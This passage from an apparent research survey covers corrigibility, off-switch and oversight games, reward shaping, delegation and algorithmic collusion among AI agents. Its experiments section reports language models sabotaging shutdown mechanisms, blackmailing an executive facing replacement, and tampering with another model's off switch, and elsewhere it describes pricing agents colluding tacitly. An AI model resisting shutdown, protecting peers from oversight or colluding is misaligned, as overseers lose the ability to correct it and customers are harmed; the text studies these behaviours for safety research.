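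*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies a related game in which each of two agents can choose between two actions or ask a human, who picks the better one with probability p. In one case, each agent has an action that is best whatever the other does, but doesn't know which action it is. Both agents then ask over a wide range of beliefs if the human is reliable enough. In another case, the agents don't know whether their interests conflict. Both still ask under some conditions, but under others an agent becomes less willing to ask as the human becomes more reliable.

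Dable-Heath and colleagues also have a theorem about an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. Suppose the defender is 70% sure that blocking a connection is better than allowing it, either mistake causes a loss of 4, and the human is right with probability p. Asking the human instead of blocking lowers the expected loss by 0.3 × 4 × p, because the human may correct a mistake, and raises it by 0.7 × 4 × (1 − p), because the human may introduce one. The decrease is larger if p is above 0.7, so the defender asks if the human is more likely to be right than it is. If the human is always right, any uncertainty about which action is better is enough to make the defender ask. If the human guesses at random, the defender never strictly prefers to ask.

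This result holds for any strategy the defender expects from the attacker. But the attacker in the model doesn't know the human exists, and the human sees the attacker's move before giving advice. An attacker who knew about the human might try to mislead them, which would lower p. Dable-Heath and colleagues ask whether learning agents could "learn their way" out of the conditions under which they defer, but leave the question open.

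### When the human also learns

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and lets the human adapt. At each step, the agent either plays (carries out its proposed action) or asks, while the human either trusts or oversees. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

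Their main theorem has two conditions. The first is that the game is a potential game, meaning that a single function Φ of both policies changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes its policy. The human's value then equals Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy. The second condition, called ask-burden, is that this term doesn't fall when the agent asks less. If the agent benefits from playing instead of asking in some state, Φ rises and the other term doesn't fall, so the human's value doesn't fall either.

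One way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. If each of their rewards instead differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that bound is 4. If the common reward is between 0 and 1 per step, its total value is at most 10, so a discrepancy of 10% per step can reduce the human's total value by up to 40% of that maximum.

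The theorem's guarantee also holds at an equilibrium where the agent never asks and the human always trusts. If the human always trusts, asking changes nothing except to lower the agent's payoff slightly, so the agent does better by never asking. If the agent never asks, overseeing likewise only lowers the human's payoff, so the human does better by always trusting. This is a Nash equilibrium however large the penalty for unsafe actions is, and the agent does whatever it was going to do anyway. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium with the least possible oversight exists if any safe pair of policies does, but they compare it only with other safe policies. Learning in a potential game leads to some equilibrium, but not necessarily the safe one.

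In their experiments, the players did learn to behave safely. In a gridworld with lava that the agent had never met in training, the agent began by asking about half the time, and the human began by overseeing about half the time. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing both settled at 28%. Overman and Bayati then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, while the simulated human oversaw at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. No real person took part, and a real supervisor who had got used to trusting the agent might start much closer to the bad equilibrium.

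These results cover one agent and one human. Overman and Bayati suggest that potential games could also keep larger groups aligned, but leave the formal extension to future work. The results extend directly if every agent shares the human's reward, because whatever raises one player's value then raises everyone's, but agents from competing firms will not share a reward.

### What the human doesn't know

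Both versions of the off-switch game assume that the human knows the true value of each plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even an agent that shares the goal of a perfectly rational human may have a reason to bypass the human.

In their example, an agent has code for deleting some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

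| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the human can't tell whether it has legacy or modern code. The average payoff from approving is −1 on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the human approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair's best policy is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern, which raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

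The agent still defers if the human knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed. In the example, reporting the code type would raise the payoff from waiting to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which giving the human more information, giving the agent less, or allowing them only limited communication makes the best policy less deferential.

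This analysis covers one agent, but the problem probably gets worse with more. A person who supervises ten agents is unlikely to know what each has observed, and whether one agent's plan is safe may depend on something that only another agent has observed.

### Ranking deference above the task

A designer can reward deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate reward functions, or heads. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact (measured with a version of AUP) and doing the task. The weights differ so much that the reward for doing the task can't outweigh the reward for waiting for approval.

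The top head should work well among other agents, because it depends only on what the agent itself does. In the advertising example, acting before the manager can decide gains agent 1 at most 0.08 and agent 2 at most 0.07. A bonus of 0.1 for waiting would therefore make waiting the best choice for each agent, whatever the other did. But such agents also wait for a human whose judgment is worse than theirs, and they need somebody to answer them every time.

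Nayebi also claims a multi-step guarantee for agents that create other agents, but it doesn't cover agents that somebody else trained. New agents inherit the five heads by definition, so the theorem assumes they are corrigible rather than proving it. The world follows a fixed transition rule, so it can include outside agents that learn only if their memories are part of the state. The low-impact head also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. If the courier moves a box while the cleaner waits, the cleaner's head registers an impact, which is the same problem the starting-state baseline has.

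Even for a single agent, the multi-step theorem covers very little. It requires three safety margins, each calculated from the weights, to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total reward that the weights allow in one step. Wider gaps between the weights don't help much, because they also raise M. Together, these inequalities require γ to be below 1/11, so the agent must value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one. The bound on the probability of failure also multiplies any error in learning or planning by a factor that grows with the number of steps. With γ at 0.05, this factor exceeds 160,000 after five steps.

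A designer has no fully general way to check an outsider's agent instead. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no program can do. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but the checker needs a description of the environment, including the other agents in it.

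An older approach, utility indifference, adjusts an agent's rewards so that it has no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown. For example, the agent could receive a reward on shutdown equal to what it would otherwise have expected to receive. This avoids the contest between the advertising agents only if the shutdown reward covers the manager's decision about both campaigns. The shutdown reward must also be updated when other agents change their behavior. Suppose the cleaner's shutdown reward is 9, the value of a free passage. When the courier starts using the passage, the cleaner's expected reward from continuing falls to 7.29, so it gains 1.71 from being switched off. If the shutdown reward is 7.29 and the courier leaves, the cleaner gains 1.71 by avoiding shutdown.

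Indifference is a weak property even with one agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that earlier work on it could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Nayebi adds that indifference doesn't ensure that an agent is honest or that any agents it creates will be corrigible. So indifference doesn't seem better than directly rewarding an agent for waiting, which at least doesn't require forecasting what the other agents will do.

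### Experiments on resistance to shutdown

Language models sometimes resist shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives rates of 88–95% for the three most capable models in that study. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

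Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that resistance disappeared in the same setting once the prompt made this priority explicit, and attributed the earlier resistance to a misguided attempt to finish the task. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions. These are good reasons not to treat the results as evidence of a drive to survive, but they are less reassuring about the off-switch game, in which an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer. The models instead resisted when the instructions were unclear and mostly complied when they were clear.

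*The Law of Stop* reports that in tests Anthropic published in 2025, leading models facing replacement blackmailed an executive in 79–96% of runs. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, language models tampered with another agent's off switch, a behavior that none of the games above includes. The eight models tested protected another model at rates of up to 99%, and did so more often when that model had been cooperative.

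*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of these models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. For Gemini 3 Flash, some rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. In a further test, four models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an AI that might be shut down. This makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation, but whatever the cause, a supervisor who relies on one model to report another's failures may not learn of them.

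## Checking a reward function when others respond to it

Designers often add extra rewards to the one they care about, to guide an agent before it first succeeds. Suppose the cleaner gets 2 points whenever it reaches the corner on the way to the spill. Going past the corner and wiping up the spill is then worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. But the cleaner can also walk back to the door and return to the corner repeatedly, which is worth 2 + 0.9² × 2 + 0.9⁴ × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5. A cleaner that maximises its return will therefore keep walking between the door and the corner and never reach the spill.

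### Bonuses that cancel out

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a potential, Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gets credit for reaching a promising state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, every potential except the first cancels, so the return changes by exactly −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Suppose the potential is 4 at the door, 6 at the corner, 8 at the spill and 0 once the floor is clean. The passage is then worth (0.9 × 8 − 4) + 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 5, and the way round is worth 4.1. Both are 4 lower than before, so their order hasn't changed. This works in every MDP, provided the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change has this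 guarantee without further assumptions about the MDP.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the proof to Markov games. The potentials cancel no matter what the other agents do, because the sum of the bonuses depends only on the sequence of states. For any given policies of the other agents, the bonuses therefore don't change the ranking of an agent's own policies, and the game has the same Nash equilibria with or without them. The potentials also cancel if the others respond to the agent or try to shape it, as long as they react to its behaviour and not to the bonuses themselves. As a claim about which policies are best, the guarantee holds for all four grades of other agent. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse, that any other form of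 bonus can change the equilibria of some game.

Devlin and Kudenko tested what agents actually learn. In their experiment, one agent first chose between a safe option worth 9 and a joint task. The joint task gave both agents 10 if they picked the same action and −10 if they didn't. The table shows what pairs of Q-learners had settled on after 100,000 episodes, over 100 runs.

| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
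| None | Coordinated on the joint task 72% of the time |
| Potentials that favour coordinating | Coordinated 100% of the time |
| Potentials that favour failing to coordinate | Never coordinated; took the safe option |
| Ordinary bonuses for failing to coordinate | Learned to fail |

With the misleading potentials, the agents lost only 1 point, because the safe option was also an equilibrium, whereas the ordinary bonuses made failure an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko explain the effect of potentials by proving that a learner with potential-based bonuses behaves exactly like one without them whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). Different starting estimates affect only how long a single learner takes to learn, but they can determine which equilibrium a group of learners reaches. In the office, a bonus for the cleaner could determine which robot gets the passage.

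A designer also cannot rely on learners to find the better equilibrium unaided. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another equilibrium gives every agent a higher reward. The risk-dominant equilibrium is roughly the one that is safer when an agent is unsure what the others will do.

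Because potentials don't change a game's equilibria, they also can't remove bad ones. In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, mutual defection remains an equilibrium under any potentials. Adding the other player's reward to each player's own removes that equilibrium. Each player then gets −2 if both cooperate, −3 if only one does and −4 if both defect, so cooperating is best whatever the other does. But this is a different game, and the designer has to justify the new rewards on their own merits.

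The early proofs also assume that the potential of a state never changes, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. Suppose the potentials come from a model that is still learning, and the corner's potential drops from 6 to 3 while the cleaner is standing there. If the cleaner gained 6 for entering the corner and loses only 3 for leaving, it has a net gain, and another agent that can influence the model could arrange this repeatedly. The sum cancels again if the cleaner loses the same number it gained, which is a simple fix, but someone has to remember to make it.

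### When the right reward is not the best one

In an MDP, by definition, an agent that maximises the designer's true reward does at least as well for the designer as an agent that maximises anything else. Economists found in the 1980s that this can fail when others respond to the agent's reward function.

*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) gives the example of a firm with a monopoly and a rival considering entry. Once the rival enters, the incumbent earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so a rival that expects the incumbent to maximise profit will enter. If the incumbent's manager is known to prefer fighting, the rival stays out, and the incumbent earns more than it would under a manager who cared only about profit.

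Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each has an agent that decides how much to produce. The margin, or price minus the cost of making one unit, is 60 minus the total output. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1's profit is q₁(60 − q₁ − q₂), and its best reply to q₂ is (60 − q₂)/2. When both agents maximise profit, each produces 20, the margin is 20 and each firm earns 400.

Now suppose firm 1 makes its agent act as if costs were 15 lower. The agent's best reply becomes (75 − q₂)/2, which leads to outputs of 30 and 15. At its true costs, firm 1 earns 450, and firm 2 earns 225. Firm 1 earns more by giving its agent this wrong goal than by having it use the true costs.

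Firm 2 can do the same. If the firms distort their agents' costs by x₁ and x₂, firm 1's profit is

(60 − x₁ − x₂)(60 + 2x₁ − x₂)/9,

which is highest when x₁ = (60 − x₂)/4. That gives 15 against an honest rival. When both firms choose their best distortion, x₁ = x₂ = 12 and each earns 288. A firm that went back to the honest reward would earn only 256, so neither wants to be the first to stop. The table includes what customers gain, meaning the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid. The last row shows the outputs that give the firms the highest total profit.

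| | Outputs | Margin | Profits | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both honest** | 20, 20 | 20 | 400, 400 | 800 |
| **Firm 1 distorts by 15** | 30, 15 | 15 | 450, 225 | 1,012.5 |
| **Both distort by 12** | 24, 24 | 12 | 288, 288 | 1,152 |
| **Cartel** | 15, 15 | 30 | 450, 450 | 450 |

Whether the distortion raises firm 1's profit depends on the other agent's grade. If firm 2 always produced 20, firm 1's distorted agent would produce 27.5 and earn about 344, less than the 400 it would earn with an undistorted reward. The distortion also lowers profit if firm 2's output drifts, because firm 1's extra production has no effect on that output. The guarantee therefore holds against fixed and drifting agents but not responsive ones. Distorting the reward is a form of opponent shaping in which the owner, rather than the agent, does the shaping, and the agent need not know that it has a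 rival.

The direction of the distortion depends on the market. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) found that owners overpay their managers for production when firms compete on quantity, and underpay them for it when firms compete on price and their products differ. According to *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987), delegation makes the first market more competitive and the second more collusive. Customers gain in the first and lose in the second, so a misstated reward isn't always bad for the public. But by the same logic, a carmaker would have a reason to build cars that yield less often than their passengers would want, if other cars learn to yield to them.

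Learning agents probably make such distortions easier. A human manager's contract deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a learning rival only needs to see the output. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses users who declare their costs or preferences to regret-minimising agents. In markets like this one, these agents' average play converges to the only Nash equilibrium of the game with the declared costs, so the profits above also apply to learners. The paper's example is the same market on a different scale.

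Kolumbus and Nisan found that a user can gain by misreporting to their agent even when the user has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. In one of their games, both users end up better off, and the first user's payoff rises from 2 to almost 3. Users also gain by misreporting to their bidding agents in a second-price auction, even though honest bidding is the best strategy for a person bidding directly. In a first-price auction, users prefer to tell their agents the truth, although people bidding for themselves should bid below their true value.

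Kolumbus and Nisan call a game manipulation-free if everyone reporting honestly is a Nash equilibrium among the users. A designer could restore the guarantee by checking for this property first, but the check has to cover what every other owner might tell their agent, which a designer is unlikely to know.

### Several people, each with an agent

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, take the agents as given and ask how well the people those agents represent will do. In a delegation game, each person has one agent, only the agents act, and an agent's preferences may differ from those of the person it represents. Four measures, each between 0 and 1, describe such a game.

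| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | An agent's preferences with its owner's |
| **Individual capability** | An agent's payoff with the best and worst it could get, given what the others do |
| **Collective alignment** | Each agent's preferences with those of the group as a whole |
| **Collective capability** | The agents' total payoff with their worst equilibrium and the best possible total |

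To calculate individual alignment, one first subtracts the average from each list of values and divides by the length of the resulting vector. The alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two results. Suppose a passenger values three routes at 2, 1 and 0, and the car values them at 20, 0 and 10. The adjustment removes the difference in scale and gives the vectors (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). The distance between them is 1, so the alignment is 0.5.

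Controlling each agent well does not guarantee a good outcome for the agents' owners. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Naming 99 against 100 earns 101, so each player wants to undercut the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Perfectly aligned and rational agents would therefore earn their owners 2 each instead of 100, even though the players' interests are nearly the same, since both want the lower number to be high. Sourbut and colleagues proved that there are games with a single equilibrium in which individual alignment and capability are perfect, collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1, and the owners still lose almost everything.

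Even agents that cooperate perfectly may not produce the best total for their owners. Suppose outcome X is worth 3 to one person and 10 to another, and Y is worth 4 and 2. X has the higher total, 13 to 6. But if the first person's agent has a reward function that multiplies its owner's values by ten, the agents' totals are 40 for X and 42 for Y, so they choose Y. Each agent still has exactly its owner's preferences, but the first person's values get ten times as much weight in the agents' total.

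The main theorem puts these failures into one bound. In the simplest case, the agents make no individual mistakes and the people's preferences are all r times as strong as their agents'. The loss in average welfare, compared with the best possible outcome, is then at most

(4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(1 − CC)(w* − w₀),

where n is the number of people, mᵢ is the strength of person i's preferences, IAᵢ is the alignment of their agent, CC is collective capability, w* is the agents' best possible average payoff, w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium, and K depends on how one measures distance. The full version adds terms for individual mistakes and unequal weights. Mistakes can matter a great deal, because in some games arbitrarily small ones reduce everyone from the best outcome to nearly the worst.

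Sourbut and colleagues tested the bound on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, changing one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The owners' welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. In games with up to 1,000 outcomes, the pattern was the same but the bound was looser. The researchers also tried to estimate the measures from samples of play. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate. Capability was much harder, because agents that always play the same way never show what else they could have achieved, and watching them only as a group doesn't reveal how capable each one is alone.

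The bound applies to any outcome the agents reach, including one reached by learning, but collective capability can change as they learn, so a certificate based on last month's play may no longer be accurate. The bound also covers only the people who have agents. With honest profit rewards in the market above, individual alignment is perfect and the bound is (1 − CC) × (450 − 400). Raising collective capability from 0 to 1 reduces the firms' loss from 50 each to nothing. The firms then act as a cartel, and their customers, who aren't players in the game, gain 450 instead of 800.

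### High prices without an agreement

Pricing software is the best-documented case of this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces current research to Calvano and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that Q-learning agents in a simulated market can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), such agents don't need to communicate explicitly, but how stable the high prices are depends on timing and on what the agents can observe.

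The usual explanation is that patient agents can punish each other. Suppose both firms in the market above produce the cartel output of 15, and each will go back to 20 forever if the other produces more. A firm that cheats does best to produce 22.5, which earns 506.25 once and 400 from then on. Staying in the cartel earns 450 every time. Cheating doesn't pay if

450/(1 − γ) ≥ 506.25 + 400γ/(1 − γ),

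which is true when γ is at least about 0.53. A designer who sets γ to 0.9 for ordinary technical reasons has therefore made a cartel possible.

High prices can also arise without any threat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) concerns firms that repeatedly fit a wrong model of demand and then choose the best price according to that model. One such error is to leave out the rival's price. Suppose firm 1 has no costs and sells 60 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, and the same holds for firm 2 with the prices swapped. In equilibrium both charge 20 and earn 800. If the two prices have tended to rise and fall together, each firm, leaving out its rival's price, will estimate that it sells 60 − p units at a price of p. The best price then appears to be 30, which is what a cartel would charge, and each firm earns 900.

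The paper also reports a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that prices end up above the competitive level when one firm commits to any low-regret algorithm and another approximately optimises against it. Low regret usually counts in an algorithm's favour, but here it doesn't protect customers from higher prices.

Language models can produce similar results. Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents built on them reached high prices without instructions to collude. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 study in which firms run by language models with persistent memory divided up several markets among themselves without communicating. It also cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that harm customers by exploiting the biases of the customers' own shopping agents.

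Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that real firms use different models, prompts and data, and finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. In the cartel example, a firm with γ = 0.9 would keep to the agreement but a firm with γ = 0.5 would cheat. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most studies cover only two firms, while theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more firms. Prices may also depend on whether an algorithm learns from what it would have earned at other prices.

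Still, *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A regulator who examined only the first station to adopt the software would have missed the problem.

Calling these high prices reward hacking would be misleading, because the agents earn real profits, which is what their owners asked for. Owners and regulators had relied on competition to make a plain profit reward acceptable to everyone else, and competition depends on how the other agents behave. A reward function that was harmless among slow human competitors may therefore need an extra term, or an outside rule, once the competitors are learning agents.

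### Learning a reward from strategic behaviour

When nobody can write down the right reward, a system can try to infer it from what people or other agents do. This inference is ambiguous even with one agent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward function can't be detected from a given kind of data. For example, adding potential-based bonuses doesn't change which policies are optimal, so observing an optimal policy can't show whether the reward includes them. That ambiguity is harmless when the goal is to find a good policy, since any of the candidate rewards will work. The paper also notes that data from several tasks can reduce ambiguity.

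Strategic behaviour adds a more harmful kind of ambiguity. Suppose an observer sees the two firms produce 30 and 15, and assumes that each agent maximises its owner's profit. If A is firm 1's margin per unit when total output is zero, its best reply is (A − q₂)/2, so A = 2q₁ + q₂ = 75. The same calculation for firm 2 gives 60, so the observer concludes that firm 1's unit costs are 15 lower. But the two firms have the same costs, and firm 1 has distorted its agent's reward.

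Data from more situations doesn't correct the error, because the agent maximises the distorted reward and so behaves like the agent of a low-cost firm against every rival. The error matters when somebody uses the inferred reward. If firm 2 left the market, an agent with the inferred reward would produce 37.5 and earn firm 1 about 844, while an agent with the true reward would produce 30 and earn 900. To find the true reward, the observer needs other evidence, such as the firm's accounts or the agent the firm chooses when its rival can't respond.

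A cartel leads to the opposite mistake. If both firms produce 15, the same formula gives A = 45, and the observer concludes that both have costs 15 higher than they do. A regulator who assumes competition would therefore think the cartel's price is fair. The observer can't tell from the outputs alone whether the firms have high costs or are holding output down because of a threat that nobody has had to carry out.

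People may also act strategically towards the learning system. Suppose an office robot sets the temperature to the average of two people's requests, which can range from 10 to 30 degrees. One wants 20 and the other 24, so honest requests would give 22. The second person can get 24 by asking for 28, but the first person's best reply is then 12, and so on until the requests are 10 and 30 and the room is at 20. A robot that accounts for this strategy can infer only that one person wants at most 20 degrees and the other at least 20. A robot that takes the requests literally will infer that they want 10 and 30 degrees.

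With three people, the robot could use the middle request instead of the average. Nobody would gain by exaggerating, because a false request either leaves the middle one unchanged or moves it further from what that person wants. But this method ignores how strongly people feel, and two of the three could still coordinate their requests. So learning a reward from strategic behaviour requires either a rule that makes honesty the best policy or a correct model of what the people or agents are trying to achieve.

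### Scores that other agents can influence

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim's list of multi-agent failures adds ways another party can make this worse, sometimes unintentionally.

In one example, which involves no learning, two bots on Amazon each set their price by a simple formula based on the other's, and they raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If one bot always charges 1% less than its rival and the other 30% more, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, and a $50 book costs more than $10 million after 49 rounds. Either bot would have settled immediately on a sensible price against a competitor whose price was fixed.

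In another of Manheim's models, an opponent exploits the errors in a victim's score. Suppose a purchasing agent chooses the offer with the highest estimated quality. Ten good offers have a true quality of 5, which the agent estimates exactly. A dishonest seller adds 100 worthless offers, whose quality the agent estimates with a standard deviation of 3. More than 99% of the time, at least one of these will score above 5, and the agent will choose a worthless offer. Random errors would cause some bad purchases even without an opponent, but the seller deliberately offers the products that the agent is worst at judging.

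An opponent can also change the evidence from which a system learns its score. Sellers can post false reviews or filter the true ones. If 60 of 100 customers are satisfied and a seller persuades half of the 40 dissatisfied customers not to leave a review, the share of good reviews rises from 60% to 75%. Every review is still honest, so checking each one for authenticity wouldn't reveal the problem.

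One proposed defence is to optimise less, for example by choosing at random from the top tenth of options instead of always taking the best. Manheim thinks this can prevent accidents but doesn't protect against an agent that sets out to exploit another. The purchasing example supports both claims. Choosing at random from the top 11 of 110 offers lowers the chance of a worthless purchase from over 99% to about 44%, but if the seller responds by adding 1,000 worthless offers instead of 100, the chance rises to about 90%.

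## Checking safety limits while agents explore

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with a cost function C(s, a) and a limit d. The agent maximises its expected return over policies that satisfy

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

If a collision has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0 and an episode is a single crossing, J(π) is the probability of a collision. The limit applies to the average cost per crossing, so a limit of 0.05 allows one collision in every 20 crossings.

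### What the single-agent methods take for granted

Constrained policy optimisation improves a policy in small steps. Before each step, the agent estimates from recent experience how a change would affect return and cost, then makes the best change that should stay within the cost limit. Lagrangian methods are simpler: they subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the measured cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. Both approaches need a cost estimate that stays valid. To be 95% confident that its collision rate is below 0.05, an agent needs 59 crossings in a row without a collision. If the other agent changes its policy halfway through, the earlier crossings are no longer evidence about the current collision rate. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods for constrained MDPs typically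 assume an environment that is stationary or changes slowly.

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that a shield makes any policy safe, both during and after learning. To build one, a designer needs a safety rule and a model of what can happen after each action. A program then works out which actions in each state leave the agent able to obey the rule forever. The guarantee depends on the model being correct. If the model assumes the courier never reverses, and the courier learns to reverse, the shield will let the cleaner drive into it.

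Other methods start from a small set of states known to be safe and let the agent extend it. The agent enters a new state only if it is confident that the state is safe and that it can get back. Suppose the cleaner has visited a storeroom 100 times and the courier has always left the door open. If the courier's habits are fixed, the cleaner can be 95% confident that the chance of getting locked in is below 3%. If the courier learns to shut the door whenever the cleaner is inside, that bound no longer holds, because the cleaner's way back depends on the courier.

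### Two agents and one collision limit

The cleaner and the courier now meet at a crossing. At each step, both choose simultaneously whether to go or wait, and they collide if both go. Each wants to go as often as possible while keeping the collision rate at or below 0.05. If the courier goes with probability q, the cleaner may go with probability up to 0.05/q, and vice versa.

At first, each agent sees the other go with probability 0.1. Each calculates that it may go with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and does so, which raises the collision rate to 0.25, five times the limit of 0.05. Each then sees the other go half the time and cuts back to 0.1, which lowers the rate to 0.01. The cycle then repeats, with an average collision rate of 0.13.

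Neither agent has made a mistake by the standards of a constrained MDP, since each picked the best permitted policy for the environment it had measured, but the single-agent guarantee fails when the other agent responds. A different starting point wouldn't help much. Agents that both start at some probability p between 0.05 and 1 alternate between p and 0.05/p forever, and their average collision rate is ½(p² + 0.0025/p²). This is never below 0.05, and it equals 0.05 only if they start at √0.05, or about 0.224.

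A cleaner that goes with a probability of at most 0.05 at each step is safe whatever the courier does, because they can't collide more often than the cleaner goes. But it waits at least 20 steps on average to cross, compared with about 4.5 steps if it goes with a probability of 0.224.

A less drastic repair is to forbid agents from changing their probabilities by more than 0.1 between one estimate and the next. The cleaner can then allow for the worst case by going with probability 0.05/(q + 0.1). Since the courier's new probability is at most q + 0.1, the collision rate is at most 0.05 in every round. Two agents that follow this rule settle at about 0.179 each, with a collision rate of 0.032. The 0.05 bound holds even if the courier responds to the cleaner or tries to shape its behavior, but only if the courier obeys the limit on changes and the cleaner measures q accurately.

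### When one agent's options depend on another's

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with limits on cost. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) studies coupled limits, where the cost depends on everyone's actions, so the policies open to one agent depend on the policies of the others. At the crossing, the cleaner may go half the time if the courier goes 10% of the time, but only 5% of the time if the courier always goes. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching alone to another policy that respects the limits. Every pair of probabilities whose product is 0.05 is an equilibrium at the crossing, including the one in which the courier always goes. In other games it can be unclear whether an equilibrium exists, and *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) describes several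 questions about existence and computation as open.

Coupled limits also undermine the Lagrangian method. With one agent, this method relies on strong duality, which means the best value under the right penalty equals the best value under the limit. If the courier goes a fixed 10% of the time and the cleaner earns 1 for going, a penalty of 10 per collision makes going worth 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, the same as waiting. The cleaner can then mix going and waiting to meet the limit exactly.

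Alatur and colleagues give a small game in which no penalty leads the agents to the best policies within the safety limit. Two agents each choose A or B and share the reward, which is 3 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and 2 if they differ. Both choosing B costs 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. The best independent policies within this limit choose B about 71% of the time and earn 3.09. If the penalty is below 1, the agents do best by always choosing B, which breaks the limit. If it is above 1, they do best by always choosing A, which earns only 3. At exactly 1, the two options tie with a Lagrangian value of 3.5, so an algorithm that has found the best penalty can still return the unsafe policy.

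Duality fails because independent policies don't average the way a single agent's do. At the crossing, the cleaner and the courier meet the limit if either one always goes and the other goes 5% of the time. But if each agent goes with the average of its two probabilities, 0.525, they collide 27.6% of the time. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves strong duality for teams assuming the set of joint policies is convex, which excludes cases like this one.

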